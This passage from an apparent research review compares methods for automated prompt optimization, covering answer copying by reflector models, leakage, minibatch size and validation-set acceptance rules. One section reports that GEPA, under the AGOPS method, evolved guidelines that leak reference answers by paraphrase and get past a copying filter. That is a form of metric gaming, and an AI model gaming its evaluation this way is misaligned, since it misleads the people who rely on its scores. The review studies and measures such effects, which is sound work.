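During the search, the reflector wrote sections called "Known Benchmark Facts" and "Known Prior Research Hints", which list training questions with their answers and source addresses. They include the number of languages for one model, the name of a company's product and the date of a central bank's policy. GEPA's standard reflection prompt, which asks for domain-specific facts, encourages this kind of edit. The copying began with the first accepted edit:

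| Candidate | Revised from | Copied share of both prompts, by words | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting prompts) | – | 0% | 0.672 |
| 1 | 0 | 24% | 0.725 |
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 0.795 |
| 3 | 2 | 40% | 0.867 |
| 4 (returned) | 2 | 48% | 0.874 |
| 5 | 4 | 59% | 0.805 |
| 6 | 4 | 50% | 0.840 |

The copied share and the validation reward rose together, with a correlation of 0.83. The same edits also added general rules, so the correlation doesn't show that copying raised the reward. Under these rules, the agent had to put the answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the page supports the claim and cite only pages in the collection.

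These rules probably caused the gain on new topics. On 200 of the 500 test questions, the score for working links rose from 0.83 to 0.91, for relevant pages from 0.80 to 0.90, and for supported claims from 0.53 to 0.62. Across all 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in reward was 0.051 to 0.107.

### Testing the prompts on the training questions

Lumer and colleagues ran the starting and returned prompts on the 24 training questions and on 96 new questions about the same 12 topics. For six of these topics, the returned prompt contains answers word for word.

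| Questions | Number | Starting prompts | Returned prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, all | 24 | 0.695 | 0.784 | 0.090 |
| Training, topics with copied answers | 12 | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.089 |
| Training, other topics | 12 | 0.783 | 0.874 | 0.090 |
| New, topics with copied answers | 48 | 0.559 | 0.630 | 0.071 |
| New, other topics | 48 | 0.627 | 0.781 | 0.154 |
| Validation | 24 | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
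| Test | 500 | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The gain on the training questions was about the same whether or not the prompt contained answers on the topic. The agent answered 22 of the 24 training questions (92%) correctly with both sets of prompts, so even a perfect list of answers could have corrected only two more and added about 0.06 to the average reward. Several of the copied answers also differed from the dataset's own.

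This test is not conclusive, because the groups are small and the agent answered each question only once per set of prompts. If the gains vary as much between training questions as between test questions, the 95% confidence interval for the training gain is about −0.04 to 0.22, which includes the validation gain of 0.202.

The prompt also can contain answers to at most nine of the 24 questions, because GEPA's reflector read three training tasks before each edit and the returned candidate came from three successive edits. Lumer and colleagues suggest that the copied text slightly hurt the agent, because the gain on new questions was 0.083 smaller for topics with copied answers. That difference is only a little larger than its standard error.

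The separation of topics is stronger evidence that the copied answers did not produce the validation gain.

When Lumer and colleagues scored the 24 validation tasks again, the agent answered 21 correctly with the starting prompts and all 24 with the returned ones. Raising one report from zero to a typical reward of about 0.85 adds 0.035 to the 24-task average, so three such reports would account for about 0.11, or roughly half of the validation gain. On 200 test tasks, the share of correct answers rose by only 3 points, equivalent to less than one task in 24. A few lucky validation tasks could therefore account for most of the gap between the validation and test gains.

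### Other seeds and a prompt without the copied text

The overstatement varied almost fivefold across the three random seeds. Lumer and colleagues take this as evidence against memorization, which they would expect to produce a steadier gap. But each seed led to a different prompt, possibly with a different amount of copied text, so memorization could vary between seeds too. The variation does show that the gap from a single run is a poor measure of memorization.

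They also removed the copied sections from the returned prompt, along with two citation examples that contained answers, and kept the general rules. On 100 test tasks, the average reward was 0.684 with the starting prompts, 0.731 with the shortened prompt and 0.767 with the full prompt. The rules alone produced 57% of the full prompt's gain.

Lumer and colleagues conclude that the copied answers have no effect, but their experiment is too small to tell. The full version scored 0.036 higher than the shortened one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.096. Even the shortened version's 0.047 gain over the starting prompts has an interval that includes zero. The copied questions and answers could still help, because they might work like DSPy's demonstrations and show the agent what a good answer looks like.

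Copied facts can also become wrong later. If the central bank changes its policy, the prompt will still contain the old date, and a fixed test set with the old answer would not reveal the error.

### Why copied answers could help on a legal task

In Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay diagnostic, accuracy reached 95% when the reflector read the test statements and 73% when it did not. The diagnostic used 30 training and 64 test statements from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and the optimizer ran for two rounds.

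This was a single run with an early version of the optimizer, and Mitra and Mahmud do not report whether the prompt contained copied statements. It could have contained paraphrases or narrow rules that fitted particular statements. The reflector might also have used the extra examples to write better general rules. Testing both prompts on a third set of statements would separate these explanations. Better general rules are unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the later optimizer barely changed accuracy on unseen hearsay statements.

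The instructions for that later optimizer forbid the reflector to reuse any scenario it was shown, even with different names. Changing "Linda and her editors" to "Sarah and her colleagues" still counts as copying, because the task model can recognize the story. Mitra and Mahmud searched the 19 final prompts for eight-word sequences that also occur in the datasets. Sixteen prompts had none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-false answers. The ban may have reduced copying, but the search cannot detect paraphrases.

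A prompt can overfit without any copied text. The final hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 mini is a six-step legal procedure that shares no eight-word sequence with the data. It gained 20 points on validation but only 2 on the test.

Several differences between the tasks could explain why reading the answers helped so much more on hearsay than it did for the research agent:

- **Room for improvement.** The starting prompt got 20 of the 64 hearsay statements wrong. The research agent got only two of its 24 training questions wrong, because it could look up the answers.
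- **What earns points.** A hearsay answer is just "yes" or "no", so knowing the label is enough for full marks. The research agent also needs good citations. The copied source addresses might help with these, but the agent still has to write claims that the pages support.
- **How much the reflector reads.** Mitra and Mahmud's published optimizer gives the reflector every training failure and success in each round. GEPA's reflector read only three tasks at a time.

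Copying training answers into the prompt seems to help most on tasks with short, fixed answers that the task model often gets wrong and cannot look up. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

### When the leaked answer belongs to the current question

Copied training answers rarely help with new questions, so a held-out test exposes them. But Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, found that GEPA can evolve instructions that leak the answer to whatever question comes next, which a held-out test cannot expose.

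The AGOPS method produces guidelines to help people write more complete requests. It tests a guideline with a language model, called the prompt writer, instead of human volunteers. The prompt writer receives the guideline, an incomplete question and the correct answer, which stands in for what a real user would know about the task. It then writes a complete prompt, and the task model has to answer from this prompt alone. GEPA revises the guideline based on the results.

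A prompt writer can most easily get a high score by giving away the answer. MBPP-Incomplete is a set of short Python problems with missing details. In an experiment on it without safeguards, the guideline came to require the key steps of the reference program, including its starting values, its loop limits and even whether a comparison used "<" or "<=".

Richter and colleagues added a filter to prevent this. It finds every six-character sequence that occurs in the answer but not in the question, and measures what share of them the new prompt contains. The filter rejects the prompt if the share is above a limit, which is between 25% and 45% depending on the dataset. After eight rejections, the task model receives the original question. The filter also rejects phrases such as "The final answer is".

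The filter reduces word-for-word copying but misses paraphrases. With the filter on, GEPA still evolved a guideline that tells the prompt writer to describe the exact algorithm in the reference answer. The guideline also describes the solutions to three specific problems, including a program that checks only the first word of a sentence.

GPT-4.1 mini solved 87.6% of the MBPP-Incomplete test problems with prompts written under this method's guideline, compared with 49.7% without an optimized guideline and 77.0% with the benchmark's complete descriptions. The prompt writer had the correct answers during this test too, so the score may include problems whose solutions leaked into the prompts.

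Some of the additional information is legitimate. The tests for one problem require the program to return "None" for an empty string, which even the complete description does not mention, so a user who wanted that behavior would have to ask for it. To measure the remaining leakage, Richter and colleagues had another model try to reconstruct the answers from the prompts. This was no easier than with complete questions on the three question-answering benchmarks, but it was easier on MBPP-Incomplete. They regard their scores as an upper limit on what real users could achieve with the guidelines.

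The same study includes an example of ordinary copying. When GEPA optimized a normal prompt for MBPP-Incomplete, it added the expected results of individual problems, such as 78.5375 for a surface area and 6875.49 for a conversion from degrees to radians. It also added an instruction for the task model to work backwards from such results to an unusual formula. Accuracy on the test problems was 33.9% before optimization and 34.1% after, so the copied results barely helped there, though they may have helped on the problems they came from.

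### An experiment with made-up labels

Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, deliberately put validation answers into prompts. Their task used made-up labels, so a model could not use a label's meaning to guess the right one. The candidates were recipes for building a prompt that included zero, two, four or eight examples from the validation set, which the program then used to choose among the candidates. With more of these examples in the prompt, validation accuracy was inflated and held-out accuracy fell.

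There was no such effect on an easier task with fictional labels that the model could work out. Every recipe had perfect accuracy on both the validation and held-out examples, so copied answers could not raise it. This fits the contrast between hearsay and the research agent. Li and Long inserted the answers themselves, so the experiment shows how copying affects scores but not how often a reflector copies.

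Their experiment on Banking77 shows roughly how large the gap can be without such leakage. The program used 64 validation questions to choose the best of 64 recipes, and the examples in the prompts came from a separate collection. The winner's validation accuracy exceeded its held-out accuracy by 2.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points with GPT-4.1 mini.

### Do few examples and a separate validation set rule out memorization?

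The research agent's optimization filled the prompt with copied answers, even though its reflector read only a few examples and a separate validation set was used to choose which prompts to keep. A separate validation set prevents copied answers from raising the score directly, but it does not remove them if the same edit also adds a useful rule.

This matters for *P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses GEPA as part of reinforcement learning. If a model fails a problem on every attempt, all attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. P²O therefore selects training problems that the model solves at most once in six attempts, and GEPA writes prompt templates that help with them, using a validation set of 300 examples. The model then trains on the solutions it produced with a template, with the template removed from the input.

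In the final tests, the model receives no template. After training on 5,000 problems from the DeepMath collection, Qwen3-4B averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.8% after training with GRPO alone. This is better evidence against memorized prompts than the size of the feedback set or the use of a separate validation set, because an answer in a template cannot directly help a model that never sees it, especially when the test problems differ from the training problems.

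Copied answers could still affect training. If a template contains the answer to a hard problem, the model might reach the right result without valid reasoning and be rewarded for it. P²O excludes any token that is less than a hundredth as likely without the template as with it, which could limit this problem by removing answers the model would never have reached alone. Lu and colleagues introduced this rule to keep training stable, not to prevent copying.

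Lu and colleagues also tested keeping the template in the input during training. This version, which did not use the token filter, averaged 55.6% accuracy on the six benchmarks, compared with 65.2% when they removed the template and 60.5% with GRPO alone. They conclude that the model had learned to depend on the template. The loss could come from copied answers or from general advice that was missing at test time, and only inspecting the templates could show which.

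## Which failures should the optimizer read, and how many at a time?

Most of the optimizers described so far show the reflector only three or four examples at a time. A larger minibatch would give the reflector a more representative sample of failures, but also more text to process. In optimizers such as GEPA, which test each edit on the examples that prompted it, minibatch size also affects how reliable the acceptance gate is.

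Suppose one kind of mistake occurs on 5% of inputs. A random minibatch of three contains at least one 14% of the time, and at least two less than 1% of the time. With 20 examples, these figures are 64% and 26%, and with 100 they are 99% and 96%. A reflector that sees a mistake only once can't easily tell a pattern from a peculiarity of that example, so small minibatches make narrow rules more likely.

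Random minibatches also contain fewer failures as the prompt improves. If the task model answers 90% of the examples correctly, a random minibatch of three contains no failures 73% of the time, which leaves the reflector nothing to correct. Sampling only failures solves this problem, but then the reflector gets no examples of what the current prompt does well.

### How much does a small gate filter out?

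With right-or-wrong scoring, GEPA's default gate accepts an edit if it fixes more minibatch items than it breaks. Suppose that an edit fixes each item with probability a and breaks it with probability b, independently of the other items. On n items, it passes with probability

Σ [n! / (i! j! (n − i − j)!)] aⁱ bʲ (1 − a − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁻ʲ

where i is the number of items fixed, j is the number broken, and the sum covers every case in which i is greater than j.

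A useless edit might have a and b both equal to 0.1. On three items, it ties if it changes nothing (probability 0.8³ = 0.512) or if it fixes one item, breaks one and leaves one alone (probability 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.048). The remaining 0.44 splits evenly between net gains and net losses, so the edit passes 22% of the time. The table gives the results for larger gates, and for a harmful and a helpful edit.

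| Edit | Chance of fixing an item | Chance of breaking an item | Passes on 3 items | Passes on 20 items | Passes on 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.10 | 0.10 | 22% | 40% | 46% |
| Harmful | 0.05 | 0.15 | 10% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Helpful | 0.15 | 0.05 | 35% | 78% | 99% |

The useless edit passes more often on 20 items than on three because the gate rejects ties, which are rarer on 20 items. Ties also explain why 20 items are hardly better than three at stopping the harmful edit, which ties 55% of the time on three items and 13% on 20. The larger gate does let the helpful edit through much more often.

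This matters because most later rewrites in Hu and Tang's loop made the prompt worse. If nine in ten edits are like the harmful edit in the table and the rest are like the helpful one, 27% of the edits that pass a three-item gate are helpful, compared with 48% for a 20-item gate and 94% for a 100-item gate.

The real three-item gate is probably weaker than this, because an edit is more likely to fix the examples it was written for than other examples. If the optimizer reads only failures and the gate tests the edit on those same items, the gate is weaker still, because an edit cannot break an answer that is already wrong. If the current prompt gets half of all examples right, the harmful edit fixes one failure in ten. It then has a 27% chance of fixing at least one of three failures and passing the gate, instead of 10%.

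Some failures are also due to chance. If the task model gets a question right in half of its runs, an edit with no effect still has a 50% chance of appearing to fix a failure on that question.

### More examples help, then hurt

In *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much text a reflector can use. They ran TextGrad on algebra problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the task model and GPT-4o as the reflector. In one version, the reflector read the whole training set in every round. Test accuracy rose as the set grew to 50 examples, then fell, although the model's context window could hold up to 110.

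Each of these runs went through its examples twice, so each had two rounds, however many examples it used. The decline therefore cannot come from fewer chances to revise the prompt. The most likely explanation is that the reflector had trouble finding the useful information in such a long input.

With minibatches, TextGrad could use 300 examples, and test accuracy was just over half a point higher than in the best run that used all its examples at once. Ding and colleagues also varied the minibatch size on a fixed set of 200 examples, with one random seed. With five examples per round, accuracy swung widely between rounds. With ten, it was slightly steadier, but much larger minibatches stopped the prompt from improving. This comparison is harder to interpret because two passes over 200 examples allow 80 revisions with minibatches of five but only four with minibatches of 100.

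Another experiment separates the total amount of evidence from the amount the model reads at once. *Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used ACE, an optimizer that collects lessons from an agent's runs in a list called a playbook. On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, the average score was 53.3 without a playbook, 58.1 when ACE updated the playbook after every run, 65.4 when it updated after every ten runs, and 55.7 when it updated after every 40.

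They then kept the batch at 40 runs but had the model summarize the lessons in small groups before merging the results. Each lesson went into two groups. The score rose to 65.8, so the model could learn from 40 runs as long as it didn't summarize them all in one step.

On Formula, a set of numerical questions about financial filings, accuracy fell from 87.0% with a batch of one to 72.5% with a batch of 100. The small-batch playbook had 264 entries, 19 of which had proved helpful at least three times, while the large-batch playbook had 21 entries, none of which had. In the large-batch playbook, generic reminders had replaced specific rules about rounding and unusual cases. General rules usually protect a prompt from overfitting, but a rule can be too general to help.

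### Momentum sampling

Small minibatches avoid overloading the reflector but make the search erratic. Ding and colleagues tried to steady it by borrowing the idea of momentum from neural network training, where each update also takes earlier updates into account. Unlike TextGrad's own momentum option, momentum sampling does not make the reflector's input longer. It changes which earlier prompt the reflector revises:

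1. Give every prompt so far a weight proportional to eˢ, where s is its average validation score.
2. Draw five prompts at random according to these weights, without repeats.
3. Score all five on the same new sample of validation examples, usually 50, and update their averages.
4. Have the reflector revise the best of the five, using a minibatch of five training examples.

If the scores are fractions between 0 and 1, a prompt with 90% accuracy gets only 11% more weight than one with 80%, because e⁰·¹ is about 1.11. The draw is then close to uniform, and step 3 does most of the selecting. A prompt that was lucky on one sample has to do well on another before the reflector builds on it. In a second version, the reflector writes the new prompt in blocks and bases each block on a randomly chosen member of the five.

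Over five random seeds, both versions of momentum sampling scored higher than TextGrad on the test sets of all five tasks. On TREC, TextGrad reached 81.9% without validation and 77.4% with it, while the two versions reached 83.4% and 85.4%. On the algebra problems, the first version raised accuracy from 84.7% without validation to 86.8%, and the gap between validation and test accuracy fell from 1.3 points to −0.2.

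Momentum sampling did not help every optimizer. With COPRO, a DSPy optimizer that rewrites prompts without written criticism, it lowered accuracy on the algebra problems from 70.8% to 68.8% in one version and to 64.0% in the other.

### What is known about GEPA's minibatch size?

No controlled study seems to have varied only GEPA's minibatch size over several random seeds. The closest is *Optimizing GEPA for production* (Wang, 2026), a report from Decagon, a company that makes customer service agents. Wang changed one setting at a time on a private task of classifying conversations, and found that minibatch size had little effect and that ten examples per reflection were enough.

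The size of the whole training set mattered more. Between 20 and 100 examples worked best, while 500 examples lowered performance by 2% and made the prompt 75% longer. Wang attributes this to overfitting, because the reflector kept adding rules for unusual cases. But the run with 500 examples also used ten times as much compute, so the extra rounds could have made the prompt longer. The full dataset had only a little over 600 examples, so the test set was probably small, and a 2% drop could be only a few answers. The report gives no repeated runs, so confirming the effect would take a more careful experiment.

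Another way to use more failures is to keep the minibatches small and read several of them in parallel. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) extends GEPA so that each round produces several candidates, each from its own minibatch. On LiveBench-Math, ordinary GEPA scored nine points lower on the test set than on the validation set. With two parent prompts and four minibatches per parent, the drop was two points, and the test score was 3.0 points higher than ordinary GEPA's.

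They suggest that the prompts carried over better because the optimizer adjusted to the validation scores less often. On HoVer, however, both versions scored higher on the test set than in validation, so there was no drop to reduce. They don't report any repeated runs, and they leave open how best to divide a fixed budget between more minibatches and larger ones.

### Nine ways to choose what the reflector reads

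Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, made the most direct comparison of different kinds of evidence. They tested nine strategies on five datasets (45 runs), with Qwen3.5-9B as both the task model and the reflector.

Their optimizer resembles GEPA. In each of 20 rounds, the program runs a parent prompt on 20 training examples and selects five groups of three from the results. The reflector writes one candidate prompt per group. In most strategies, the program tests each candidate on the three examples it was written from, then runs the best one on the validation set if it beats its parent. The validation and test sets each had 98 to 150 examples. Zhou and Cheng ran the starting and returned prompts on the test set three times and averaged the results.

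| Strategy | What the reflector reads | Validation gain | Test gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures-only | Three failures | 7.9 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Balanced-mix | Two failures and a success, or the reverse | 6.9 | 7.5 | −0.6 |
| Alternating | No examples in one call, three random ones in the next | 9.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| With-knowledge | Three random examples, with a request for domain facts | 7.3 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
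| No-examples+Val | No examples, but the gate tests candidates on three | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| No-knowledge | Three random examples, with a ban on domain facts | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Natural-mix | Three random examples | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| LLM-judge | Three random examples; a model picks the candidate to test | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| No-examples | No examples, and no gate before validation | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
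| Average | | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Failures-only had the largest average test gain and no average overstatement, which looks like a strong case for reading nothing but failures. The results for each dataset weaken it considerably:

| Dataset | Validation gain, Failures-only | Test gain, Failures-only | Validation gain, all strategies | Test gain, all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 24.5 | 33.7 | 12.7 | 15.4 |
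| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 2.0 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| GPQA | 4.7 | −3.1 | 4.9 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA | 0.0 | −0.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| IFBench | 8.5 | 2.3 | 10.7 | 2.9 |

Most of Failures-only's 8.0-point average gain comes from one run on LiveBench-Math. On the other four datasets, it gained an average of 1.5 points, which would rank it sixth of the nine strategies. Its average overstatement is zero because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Validation understated the gain by 9.2 points on LiveBench-Math and overstated it by 7.8 on GPQA.

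Luck in the starting prompt's scores could explain part of this pattern. All nine strategies on a dataset share the same validation score for the starting prompt, so if that score is too high or too low by chance, all nine overstatements shift in the same direction. On GPQA, all eight strategies that returned a new prompt gained at least 4 points in validation and lost accuracy on the test set.

The loss of 3.1 points with Failures-only on GPQA is too small to be sure of. In the first of the three test evaluations, the new prompt changed 14 of the 150 answers from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong. With 33 changed answers, a net difference of five or six is typical even if neither prompt is better.

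Each combination of strategy and dataset also had only one search. Repeating the test three times reduces the noise in the final score, but it doesn't show which prompt a second search would have found. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated their search, most of the optimized texts came out different. Repeating the search here could also change the ranking of the strategies, and a 33.7-point gain from one search may not be typical of what an optimizer gains by reading failures.

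A reflector that saw no examples, but whose candidates had to pass the three-item gate, gained slightly more on average than one that read three random examples. Much of the improvement may therefore come from trying different instructions and keeping the good ones. Removing both the gate and the choice among five candidates cut the average gain from 4.5 to 1.4 points. Even a three-item test seems useful when a larger validation set checks the winner.

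Asking the reflector for domain facts, as GEPA's standard prompt does, did not noticeably increase the overstatement, which was 2.7 points with the request and 2.5 with the ban. The request helped by 6.2 points on HotpotQA but made little difference or did some harm on most other tasks.

A later optimizer, described in *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), requires at least one failure in each group but also allows successes. The same failure can appear in several groups alongside different examples, so the reflector has more than one chance to find the general problem behind it.

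### Showing the reflector what already works

An optimizer that reads only failures can delete an instruction that helps with other inputs. *STEVE* (2026) found that one round of feedback from failures produced better prompts than one round from correct answers, but accuracy fell after many rounds on hard examples alone. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) describes a similar decline in an optimizer that edits prompts based on criticisms. The optimizer's first edit added mostly general guidance and improved the score. Later edits added narrow logic and phrases from particular examples, and some of them lowered the score.

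*Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called TRAS. After each minibatch, one model call generates criticism of the prompt from the failures, and another uses the successes to list the parts of the prompt that should stay. The reflector receives both when it rewrites the prompt. TRAS also repeats each call several times and summarizes the results, so one odd criticism has less influence.

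They added TRAS to PromptAgent, an optimizer that learns from failures, and tested it on five tasks with GPT-3.5 and five random seeds. PromptAgent alone averaged 64.0% on the test sets. The average rose to 68.9% with the comments on successes, 67.2% with the criticisms repeated and summarized, and 70.5% with both.

The risk of reading only failures was clearest when the starting prompt was already good. On questions about a table of penguins, a prompt that Davari and colleagues had optimized for GPT-3.5 scored 95.8% with GPT-4o. After PromptAgent optimized it further for GPT-4o, its score fell to 92.3%. The score rose instead to 96.7% when the optimizer also used the comments on successes, and to 98.0% when it used all of TRAS.

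Comments on successes helped most when they started after three or four rounds, because earlier comments led the optimizer to keep parts of a weak starting prompt. Summarizing up to about six criticisms helped, but with eight or ten the summaries became generic, much as ACE's playbooks did with large batches.

These results seem to conflict with Zhou and Cheng's, in which Balanced-mix gained 0.5 points less than Failures-only, but the two methods use successes differently. In Balanced-mix, each success takes the place of a failure in a group of three, while TRAS reads successes in addition to the failures and uses them only to decide what to keep. Davari and colleagues report only test scores, so their experiment shows that the prompts improved, but not whether validation scores overstated the gains by a smaller amount.

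### Grouping failures and creating new examples

A single failure shows that something went wrong but not how broadly the correction should apply. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA. Asked for an actor, the program answered "Michael J. Fox", but the reference answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". A reflector that reads only this failure might tell the task model to always give a person's full legal name, which would make many other answers wrong.

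The optimizer Forge sorts failures by cause. In one AppWorld task, an agent had to follow every artist who met certain conditions but looked only at the first page of results. In another, an agent had to accept payment requests and made the same mistake. Forge put both failures under "incomplete paginated search", even though the tasks used different apps.

When the best validation score has not improved for 15 rounds, Forge creates new training examples for the causes it has found. For the naming problem, it wrote four kinds:

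- **The same rule in a new setting:** a question that asks for another actor's full name.
- **A case where the rule does not apply:** a question that asks for the professional name of an actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson, so the right answer is "Whoopi Goldberg".
- **A small change that reverses the answer:** a question with the same clues about Fox that asks for the name he uses professionally.
- **A harder version:** a question about the musician Prince, with articles about other people called Prince added as distractions.

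The language model that wrote the examples checks each one in a separate step before Forge adds it to the feedback set. The validation and test sets stay the same.

Adding new examples to the search helped when they showed where a rule applied, but more data alone did not help. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the task model, the average test score on eight benchmarks was 55.7 with the starting prompts and 64.2 after an ordinary search. Adding examples based on randomly chosen training examples lowered it to 62.4. Basing them on the grouped failures raised it to 68.2, and using the four kinds of variation raised it to 72.2.

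Adding the new examples to the training data of three other optimizers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and ACE, also raised each one's test score on three benchmarks, by 2 to 9 points. With 100 test questions per benchmark and one random seed, any one of these nine gains could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all nine, although they are not independent, because they share test questions and new examples. This part of the study also didn't include a comparison with randomly created examples.

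### One score or separate comments?

The evaluator's feedback to the reflector on each example may matter as much as the choice of examples. In the main study of the research agent, the evaluator commented separately on each citation score. Lumer and colleagues then repeated the optimization using different kinds of feedback, with two random seeds for each kind. They tested all the resulting prompts on 120 tasks with the original scoring method.

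| Feedback | Validation gain | Test gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate comments, fine-grained scores | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| Separate comments, scores with only three levels | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| Separate comments, each answer scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| One overall score | 0.040 | −0.021 | 0.061 |

Replacing the comments with one overall score turned a test gain of 0.075 into a loss of 0.021. Lumer and colleagues conclude that separate comments make the improvements carry over to new tasks. This is plausible because a comment like "this page does not support the claim" suggests a rule that applies to any report, while a score of 0.6 could have many causes.

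The loss with the overall score is less certain than the difference between the two kinds of feedback. One of the two runs found no improvement and returned the starting prompt, so the average of −0.021 comes entirely from the other run, which must have lost about 0.042. That loss could be due to chance, because the standard error on 120 tasks is about 0.03 if results vary between tasks as much as in the main study. The overstatement differed by only 0.018 between separate comments and the overall score, which is far too little to measure with two runs each. The experiment therefore suggests that detailed feedback helps the reflector find better rules, but not that it makes validation scores more trustworthy.

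## Which ways of selecting candidates on held-out data help?

After the reflector writes its candidates, the optimizer chooses which ones to keep. A better selection method can bring the validation score closer to the prompt's accuracy on unseen examples. It can also lead to a better final prompt, but a change that achieves one may not achieve the other.

### Larger validation sets

The best evidence comes from a trial that Hu and Tang planned in writing before the first run. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on TREC, Banking77 and GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-7B on TREC. For each of these four combinations, they compared nine versions of their loop, with eight random seeds per version and 20 rounds per run. The reflector's examples came from a separate pool, so the size of the validation set did not affect them.

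Three versions used greedy acceptance, in which the best candidate replaces the current prompt if it scores higher. The other six used stricter rules, explained in the next part. The table shows, in points, the average held-out gain for each combination and the final prompt's inflation averaged over all four combinations.

| Acceptance rule | Validation questions | TREC, 1.5B | TREC, 7B | Banking77, 1.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Average inflation |
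|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 16 | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 16.7 |
| Greedy | 64 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 0.0 | −1.1 | 7.7 |
| Greedy | 256 | 24.2 | 20.4 | −0.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| McNemar's test | 16 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| McNemar's test | 64 | 14.6 | 13.6 | −0.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Select-then-confirm | 16 | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 13.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | 64 | 17.7 | 15.9 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
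| Bayes gate | 16 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 15.9 |
| Bayes gate | 64 | 20.2 | 15.8 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 7.8 |

With greedy acceptance, using 256 validation questions instead of 16 cut the inflation from 13–20 points to 1–5 points. The reduction was about 15 points in three combinations and 10.5 points on Banking77, where it was not quite statistically significant.

The larger set also led to better prompts on TREC, where the held-out gain rose by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance, and on Banking77 the loop produced no gain with any set. A larger set makes the score more accurate on every task, but it can improve the prompt only if the reflector writes good edits.

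On TREC, the 1.5B model's loop accepted 46 edits over eight runs when it scored candidates on 256 held-out questions, and 22 when it used 16 questions. A larger set gives more precise scores, which make small improvements easier to detect. More precise scores also reduce lock-in, in which the loop rejects better candidates because the current prompt's score is inflated.

In a later experiment, Hu and Tang found the same benefit when they restarted the loop from a stronger prompt, one that Qwen3.5-4B had already optimized. With 16 validation questions, the average TREC score rose by 14.8 points on validation but fell by 1.5 on unseen questions. With 256, it rose by 6.0 points on validation and 4.6 on unseen questions. They added half of the eight seeds after seeing the first results, so this is weaker evidence than the planned trial.

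Scoring a candidate on 256 questions takes 16 times as many rollouts as scoring it on 16. On TREC, the larger set nearly doubled the average held-out gain of MIPROv2, which chooses from a fixed pool of instructions, and did better with all five seeds. GEPA gained about the same with either set, probably because the smaller one left rollouts for far more search.

Hu and Tang also tried different ways of splitting a fixed 256 rollouts per round on TREC. The held-out gain was 16.7 points with one candidate tested on 256 questions, 24.2 with eight candidates tested on 32 each, and 14.6 with 16 candidates tested on 16 each. They ran only two seeds, and the differences between splits were within the variation between seeds, so the results don't show which split is best.

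### Stricter acceptance rules

Collecting more labeled examples takes work, so it would be useful to make better decisions with a small set. The three stricter rules in the trial require more evidence than a higher score alone.

**McNemar's test** uses only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If the prompts are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that answers such a question correctly. The rule accepts the candidate if, under that assumption, the probability of a result at least this favorable to it is at most 5%. A candidate that fixes five answers and breaks none passes, because the probability is 1/32, or about 3%, but one that fixes six and breaks one fails, at about 6%. With 16 validation questions, the smallest gain that can pass is 5/16, or 31 percentage points.

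**Select-then-confirm** splits the validation questions into two halves. The program picks the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other. That way, the luck that helped a candidate win doesn't also count as confirmation, but with 16 questions, each half has only eight.

**The Bayes gate** uses results from an earlier pilot run to estimate each candidate's true gain, and accepts the best one only if both its measured gain and its estimated true gain are positive. In the pilot for the 1.5B model on TREC, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the measurement errors are independent, the measured gain has to exceed

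9.4 × e² / 7.1²

where e is the standard error of the measured gain in points. If a candidate and the current prompt differ on about 10% of the questions, e is about 7.9 with 16 questions, and the threshold is 11.7 points. With 256 questions, e is about 2.0, and the threshold is only 0.7 points.

None of these rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the Bayes gate's held-out gain was 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance's on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.3 to 0.1. Select-then-confirm's was 1.6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. On TREC, McNemar's test gained 7.4 points less than greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points less with the larger one. Its inflation was low mostly because it left the prompt unchanged. It accepted only three edits in the 32 runs with 16 questions.

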